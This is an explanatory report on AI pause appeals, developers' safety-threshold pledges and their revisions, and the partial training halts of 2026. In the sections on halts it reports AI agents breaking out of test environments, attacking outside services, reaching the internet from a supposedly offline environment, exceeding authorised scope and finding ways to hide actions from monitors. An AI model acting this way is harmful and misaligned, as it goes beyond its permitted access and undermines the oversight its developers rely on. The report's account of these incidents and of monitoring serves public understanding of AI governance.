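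Milmo reports in *AI-focused tech firms locked in ‘race to the bottom’, warns MIT professor* that Tegmark blamed the developers' refusal on competition, saying they were in a "race to the bottom". His institute had assumed that the companies would welcome a pause, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure to continue. This is the assurance game from the first section, but the letter gave each firm little reason to expect the others to stop. It would have needed the leading companies' signatures on the same promise and a way to detect large training runs.

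### Would a pause have helped?

Supporters argued that developers were building systems faster than anyone could learn to control them or governments could regulate them. If a future system could outwit the people in charge of it, they argued, a law passed afterwards might come too late. They also pointed to a pause in biology in 1974, when leading scientists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar in California agreed safety rules the following year, and the research then resumed.

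Asilomar shows that researchers can stop voluntarily, but they did so under easier conditions than AI developers faced in 2023. The scientists who asked for the halt worked in the field themselves, most of the research took place in universities, and the American government paid for much of it and could attach rules to its grants. An AI developer that stopped would have had to justify the decision to investors.

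The most common objection was that a pause would benefit whoever ignored it. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could warn about AI, did not support the letter because he thought the research would happen in China instead. Tegmark replied that China had been stricter with its technology companies than the United States, and that the Communist Party had reasons to fear a company with a superintelligent machine. His reply is a reason to think China might negotiate, but it doesn't show that China would have stopped because some American companies had.

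The institute also replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Events mostly support this. OpenAI said it was not training a successor to GPT-4, and Google did not announce Gemini's largest version until 6 December (*Compute-intensive models*, a table of Epoch AI's data). But the institute conceded that the safety measures it wanted would take longer than six months, and a longer pause would give rivals more time to catch up.

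Some critics worried that chips would keep improving during a pause, so developers might afterwards train much larger models all at once, causing a sudden jump in ability that would be harder to manage than gradual progress. The jump would depend on the length of the pause. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, a six-month pause would add only about 15%, while a ten-year pause would multiply it by 16. Developers could also stockpile chips and improve their methods on small models, which would make the jump larger. Pausing chip purchases as well as training would make it smaller, but the institute didn't ask for that.

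Critics also thought a pause would slow safety research, because researchers learn most by testing their ideas on the systems that might be dangerous. Before large language models, people who worked on AI safety had to rely mostly on theory and toy experiments. This is a good argument against a pause of many years, but a weaker one against a pause of six months, since researchers had hardly begun to understand GPT-4. Altman said that OpenAI's work on top of GPT-4 raised "all sorts of safety issues" that the letter had left out.

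A short pause might also become a long one. Nobody knew how to prove a model "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", so governments that adopted this standard might never have let training resume. Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months in 2011 and ended up abandoning nuclear power. A ban lasting decades would delay whatever AI could do for medicine and prosperity. As computing became cheaper, it would also require ever more intrusive policing to stop people from training powerful models in secret. Supporters could answer that these drawbacks are worth accepting if the danger is as great as they think, so much of the disagreement was about how great the danger was.

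### What the letter changed

The letter had no visible effect on what developers trained. Its effect on public opinion is harder to judge. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the debate had increased public unease and made it more normal to voice deep fears about AI. Tegmark cited a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted "some kind of pause".

That figure is weak evidence of the letter's influence. Respondents could support "some kind of pause" without giving anything up, and the phrase could cover anything from a delay to one product to a worldwide ban. ChatGPT had reached the public only four months before the letter, and many people would have become worried about AI after using it or reading about it. Separating the letter's effect from ChatGPT's would require asking the same question before and after the letter, ideally of both people who had heard of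 the letter and people who hadn't.

Politicians paid more attention to AI in the months that followed. The White House persuaded leading developers to make voluntary safety commitments, and Britain invited governments to a summit on AI safety. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, called the commitments "not nearly up to the task". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, gave it some of the credit for the attention but thought little else had changed (Marcus, *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*).

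No government imposed the moratorium. The European Union had proposed its AI law in 2021, so the letter can't have prompted it, although it may have influenced the final text. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, a requirement similar to one of the institute's requests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Aguirre had hoped that Congress would pass a law in 2024, but it didn't.

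Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had done harm. He called it "virtue signaling" and said the people behind it had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. He was running a competing business, but an appeal that comes mostly from outsiders does have this weakness.

### The appeals of 2025

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other prominent figures called on governments to agree international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. These would be uses and behaviours that no country should allow, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons. A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely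 and the public strongly supported building it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the statement.

Both appeals mainly concerned what governments should forbid, whereas the 2023 letter first asked companies to stop voluntarily. Neither has produced a binding international agreement, and the red-lines campaign seems very unlikely to get one by its deadline. Under a ban on superintelligence, developers could also still argue that the systems they are training now are not covered.

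The heads of AI companies are much more willing to sign statements that don't call for them to do anything. In May 2023, the heads of all the major companies signed a sentence that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war but did not call for any restriction. None of them had signed the superintelligence statement by October 2025, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. Downs and colleagues described the same pattern in treaties.

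### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Within about a week, 1,324 had signed. The software developer Simon Willison listed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories.

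An open letter from employees at the biggest AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly carry out themselves. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the letter as an appeal to slow AI development, but the request was more modest. The blogger thezvi endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stressed that it was about preparing for future coordination, not changing the pace now. Because the letter did not ask developers to stop, whether they stop or continue is not a measure of compliance with it.

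Tools for verifying rivals' training runs would mostly address the problem the 2023 letter left open, because a developer could then agree to slow down without having to trust its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view in the industry that no company could risk slowing down alone. Altman said the day after publication that he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

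The American government could already hold up individual models. According to Fortune (2026), export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that year, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those restrictions delayed AI products more than any open letter had. But they limited access to finished models, and the employees were worried about how fast companies were developing new ones.

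In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported Pachocki's view that no developer had solved AI control and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had by then paused part of its development, but Axios attributed the pause to a security incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had attacked another company, not to the letter.

### Whether employees have more influence

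An appeal from employees should carry more weight than one from outsiders. Employees know what their companies are building, so executives can't easily dismiss them as ignorant. Many also own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, which makes their concern more believable. Above all, they can leave, and a developer's best researchers may go to a rival.

There is some evidence that employees can influence a company by threatening to leave. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and a few resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the company's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days, though investors had also pressed for his return.

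Neither case involved employees making their company give up its main business. The drone contract was tiny by Google's standards, and OpenAI's staff wanted the company to continue under the same leader, which also protected the value of their shares. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did not threaten to resign, and an employee takes little risk by signing a statement the chief executive has also signed. Executives' support makes the letter more useful for lobbying governments but weaker evidence of how far employees would go against their employers' wishes.

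## AI developers' promises to stop at a danger threshold

In September 2023, six months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, Anthropic published a pledge to stop building more powerful models whenever it lacked the safeguards that its own tests showed they needed. Sixteen companies made a similar promise in Seoul the next year. By December 2026, no developer seems to have announced that such a promise had forced it to abandon a model, and Anthropic had withdrawn the original version of its pledge.

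### How the pledge works

An AI developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It tests its models for that capability, specifies the safeguards a model with the capability would need, and promises not to train or release such a model until those safeguards are in place.

Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 applied to the chatbots available at the time. Level 3, for models that could substantially help people cause a catastrophe, required stronger barriers against misuse and theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Under the policy, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models got ahead of its safeguards.

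The tests had to give enough warning, so Anthropic planned to repeat them every three months, or whenever its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to design them so that a model that triggered no alarm would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous capability. The next test would then come before that point.

Anthropic's 2023 promise did not depend on what rivals did, so in principle it held no matter how much business the company would lose to them. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe.

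After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found four small lapses (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible. It then relaxed the rules, extending the interval to six months and replacing the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. It argued reasonably that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests, but a company that writes its own rules can always respond to a breach by relaxing them.

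### Sixteen companies in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how it would keep risks below them, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't.

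The leading companies signed the Seoul commitments, though they had not signed the 2023 open letter. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and nobody was responsible for checking, so none could count on a rival to stop at any particular point.

The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025. Two of the twelve were not among the sixteen original signatories, so at least six of the sixteen missed the deadline for publishing, the easiest part of the promise.

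*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored those twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted its peers' best practices would have scored only 52%. The study measured what companies had written, and a company could write an excellent framework and ignore it. But vagueness is a particular problem in a promise to stop, because a developer can always argue that it hasn't reached a vague threshold.

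### A threshold that produced safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. The release went ahead because the safeguards were ready.

Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with spurring its staff to develop better filters for dangerous content by making safeguards a condition of launch. If so, the pledge had an effect without causing a halt, because staff built the safeguards to avoid delaying a product. The evidence is mostly Anthropic's word, and a company has other reasons to keep its product from helping terrorists. But the account is believable, since engineers and executives both care about launching on time.

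Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way this influence works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. Such reputational pressure through the job market probably works better for practices that require little sacrifice than for giving up a model.

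Anthropic had narrowed its Level 3 security requirements eight days before they took effect with the release of Opus 4. Level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's reason, given in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, not from the few employees who might be able to steal one. That may be right. In March it had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it was a bad rule or because the company was about to break it.

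### Making the promise depend on rivals

In a footnote added to its policy in October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the American government to act.

OpenAI put a similar provision in the main text of its safety framework in April 2025. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

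| Developer and date | What it promises at its threshold | How rivals affect the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | no general release until an internal body accepts the case that the model is safe | Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | to stop development if it cannot reduce a critical risk | the threshold covers only catastrophes that Meta's model would "uniquely enable" |
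| OpenAI, April 2025 | safeguards before releasing a "High" model, and a halt to developing a "Critical" one until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

Meta's condition is easy to miss because it is part of the threshold's definition. If a competitor's model could already help someone carry out the same attack, Meta's model would arguably not be the unique cause, so Meta would not have to stop.

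xAI's framework of August 2025 relies more on test scores. For example, xAI set a limit for release of lying in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty, which is not very demanding. It also said it might temporarily shut down a running system that would make a catastrophe much more likely, but it did not clearly promise to halt training.

The argument for these exceptions is strongest where the danger is misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model gives it, so one careful company protects few people if a careless one offers the same help. The argument is weaker where the danger is developers losing control of an AI system, because each additional system could go wrong by itself. Exceptions can also lead to more exceptions, since if one company relaxes its safeguards because of a rival, a third can cite them both to justify relaxing its own.

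### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy that set this threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the change the framework's most significant update yet. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

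Anthropic gave three main reasons. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

The second reason was that governments had not acted. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade them to impose the same safeguards on everyone, but the American government had become more interested in competitiveness.

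Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

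All three reasons rested on an argument about rivals. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

This is a serious argument, but any developer can use it, including the one everyone else is worried about. It also depends on how much Anthropic's continued presence at the frontier reduces the danger, which Anthropic is badly placed to judge impartially. And uncertainty about a threshold isn't by itself a reason to continue. Under the old policy, Anthropic responded to the same uncertainty by adding safeguards as a precaution.

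The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the rewrite *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had gone back on promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made those promises and argued for changing them, thought such specific commitments had been a mistake. That may excuse Anthropic for dropping them, but it doesn't help people who had believed them.

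In a second post, thezvi wrote that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment", because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. The same was true of the first version, as Anthropic showed by rewriting it. He also cited the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argued that Anthropic's experiment in governing itself has largely failed if the company is ahead of its rivals and still does not meet the standards it recommends for the whole industry.

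The rewrite may also make it harder for firms to agree on a joint pause. In the first section's example, a firm would stop only if it thought there was more than a five-eighths chance that the others would too. After February 2026, rivals had good reason to think Anthropic was less likely to stop. But Anthropic's 2023 promise had not persuaded any rival to make an equally unconditional one, so rivals may not have put much trust in it anyway.

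### The text in force

The version in force since July 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
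| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | to delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one has weak or unknown protections | no promise to delay |

The third row is not in the policy's own list, but it follows from the other two and describes the most likely situation in a race. The first promise applies when Anthropic would lose little business by delaying. The second is more demanding, because Anthropic would have to wait while safer competitors carried on. But it applies only with strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards, and companies keep much of that information secret.

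Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to do so. Its chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals are creating similar risks anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

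Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the change with a justification. Anthropic addresses these legal requirements in a separate document, so breaking a promise in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* would not necessarily violate the law.

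### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

In August 2026 OpenAI came closer than any other developer to stopping at a threshold. Under its 2025 framework, a model reached the Critical level for cyberattacks if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule this out for its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model if that work did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

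On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, according to AFP. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The release did not necessarily break OpenAI's promise, because the framework allowed a Critical model to go ahead once OpenAI had adequate safeguards. But OpenAI itself judged both how dangerous the model was and whether the safeguards were adequate for it to sell the model, and it reached both conclusions within a few weeks.

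### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

Anthropic considers AI research dangerously automated if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if AI is improving at least twice as fast as it would without AI's help, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count AI merely keeping progress steady while other sources of improvement slowed.

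In early November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November said it had met it. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. On 9 November it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain.

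METR had been checking the figures from inside the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress was 1.97 times as fast, just short of double. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it by the time of the report.

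METR estimated the acceleration at about 1.3 to 3 times, a range too wide to show whether the true figure was above or below two. Readers outside the company know even less, because Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that it had "redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing exactly what drove the acceleration would help other developers go faster.

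Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all its critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for threats, and test whether its models have acquired dangerous goals. It also plans to publish the results for outside review. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before its shares began trading.

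Neither of the two promises to delay seems to have applied. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei thinks leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic would therefore have struggled to find clear evidence that nobody else was close. Its competitors also had not shown that they had contained the risk.

Anthropic postponed training its next model, but Amodei called the delay proactive, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* mentions no clause that required it. The threshold may still have influenced the decision. But Anthropic had also just told investors that it may lose sight of how its own models develop, which gave it reason to slow down even if its policy didn't require it.

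The policy that Anthropic abandoned in February had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, and would have required the company to stop if it lacked the corresponding safeguards. The rewrite may therefore have removed that requirement nine months before it would have mattered. But the definitions had changed, and Anthropic might have had enough safeguards or might have revised the rule in November instead. It was already considering another revision, intended to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

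### Scoring the 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and telling the public about risks. They are the best-studied test of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises, though none was a promise to stop.

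*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from insiders. A company got a point for an indicator only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53%.

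Scores for protecting model weights averaged only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta, scored zero. Some of the 11 hardly develop models, so the commitment did not really suit them. Others may have good security but not describe it, since details could help a thief.

The scores measure only what companies disclosed. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, so some may have kept promises without getting credit. The scores also can't show whether the White House commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models just as thoroughly without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of the commitments. Companies that signed early tended to score higher, but they were also the largest developers, with the most staff to do the work and write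 about it.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google's parent company Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now called SpaceXAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to prevent the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team must make sure these controls work. The accord also provides for an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported.

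The accord includes no promise to stop and sets no common threshold at which a company would have to consider stopping. It may still improve on the 2023 commitments, which had no way to check whether companies kept them. An auditor who found that a company's controls had failed would at least create a record that directors and courts could use. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and a company can ignore the auditor's findings.

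Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and in October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. It is unclear whether Clayton will check individual companies. An executive order Trump signed in June also asks for a month of government access to new models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

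Amodei signed the accord but wants Congress to go further. He considers stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", but the law he proposed in November would let regulators block a model's training, internal use or release if they judged the risk unacceptable. The developer would then no longer decide for itself whether it had reached the point at which it had promised to stop.

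## The pauses that AI developers carried out in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their own work several times in 2026 without any legal order to do so. Both kept selling their existing models, and the halts that have ended lasted from about eleven days to several weeks. None seems to have been a response to a request from outside. (Anthropic's suspension of two models under American export controls was not voluntary, so it doesn't count here.)

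### OpenAI's summer halts

In July OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI also stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume.

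The public learned about this four weeks later, on 18 August, from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning improves a model by giving it feedback on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI gave no dates for the pause, which followed the July incident and had apparently ended by the announcement. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

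Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued during the pause. OpenAI's policy staff stressed in a newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, that it was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

The incident was one reason for slowing down, and OpenAI's safety framework was another. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber abilities on 7 August, the framework required the company to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily. Eleven days after the warning, much of the work on Astra was still waiting to move to more secure computers.

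OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and disclosed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), when it was still holding back some smaller experiments. By then it had extended its automatic monitoring, which had previously missed some training runs in which models used tools. OpenAI estimated that this ongoing monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it uses to run the models being monitored.

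### The September pause

On 20 September, a model in training got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. OpenAI stopped that training run and later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the company's incident report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). (Inference means running a model rather than training it.) The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. OpenAI also said it would never resume training the model involved, which was the clearest permanent halt of the year.

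OpenAI's own statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, dates the incident to 20 September. Some reports, including NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, give 2 September, probably because the zero was dropped in copying.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. The wider pause may have been slightly shorter, because the company stopped the affected run first. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so for more than three weeks outsiders had reason to think the pause was still in effect.

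During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems to look for ways out. The agents found flaws that gave them limited internet access in almost every service that still had some outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents had found no route they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI patched the flaws and now trains its frontier models on a stored copy of parts of the web, without live internet access.

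This is fairly good evidence that the pause improved security. OpenAI might have found the same flaws while training continued, but it would have been running its most capable models in an insecure environment. During the pause it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

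Outsiders have confirmed only part of OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, had examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

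OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, OpenAI cited the decision in *Managing frontier AI risk* as an example of how it handles such risks. It could still release a corrected version, so this may turn out to be a delay.

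### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, though the incidents were less severe. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Less than two weeks earlier, it had said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's own pause may have been under way at the time.

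Anthropic's longest halt was in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a large model, in which the model learns from a large body of data. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to protect the model's weights better against theft and make the model follow its intended behaviour more reliably. If it isn't satisfied in January, it will wait longer.

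Small-scale research continued, but Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Reassigning staff is a more convincing sign of sacrifice than postponing a date, because those people can't improve the next model's abilities while doing other work.

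Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security research if it judges internal use safe. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build its successor. Amodei calls this a first step towards a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement, in which a model would build a better version of itself without human involvement.

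### The halts side by side

| What stopped | What went on | Length | Trigger | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | other research | varied | incident | 18 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | smaller training runs, products | two weeks | incident | 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | smaller training runs, tests | until 28 August | incident and Astra's test results | 18 August (restart: 1 September) |
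| OpenAI: work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | work that met them | from 7 August, varied | Astra's test results | 7 August |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | products | about 11 days | incident | late September (restart: 23 October) |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | sales of GPT-6 Astra | open-ended | internal tests | 28 September |
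| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations, riskier training environments | products | several weeks | incidents | 31 August |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | small-scale research, products | at least six weeks from November | precaution | 26 October |
| Anthropic: use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | safety and security research | 14 days per model | precaution | 30 November |

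No outside organisation appears to have verified that any of these halts happened as the company described. METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's systems, which is different from checking whether a particular run had stopped. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and may be able to see whether pretraining waits until January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software developer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic first mentioned a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, among the investor risks in its share prospectus. Because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, the developer accepts that the schedule changed in some way.

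### Accidents and precautions

After the July and September incidents, OpenAI had strong selfish reasons to stop. If it had carried on in the same environment, its models might have attacked more companies, leading to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. In the first section's terms, the expected harm and pressure were high, and pausing some kinds of training for two weeks was a comparatively small setback. OpenAI shut down the service on 20 July, eight days before the AI companies' employees published their letter, so the letter can't have prompted the first halt.

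A pause for repairs also has a natural end. OpenAI could limit its pause to eleven days because it had a specific gap to close and a way to test whether it had closed it. A company worried about abilities its next model might have can't point to one repair that would resolve its concern.

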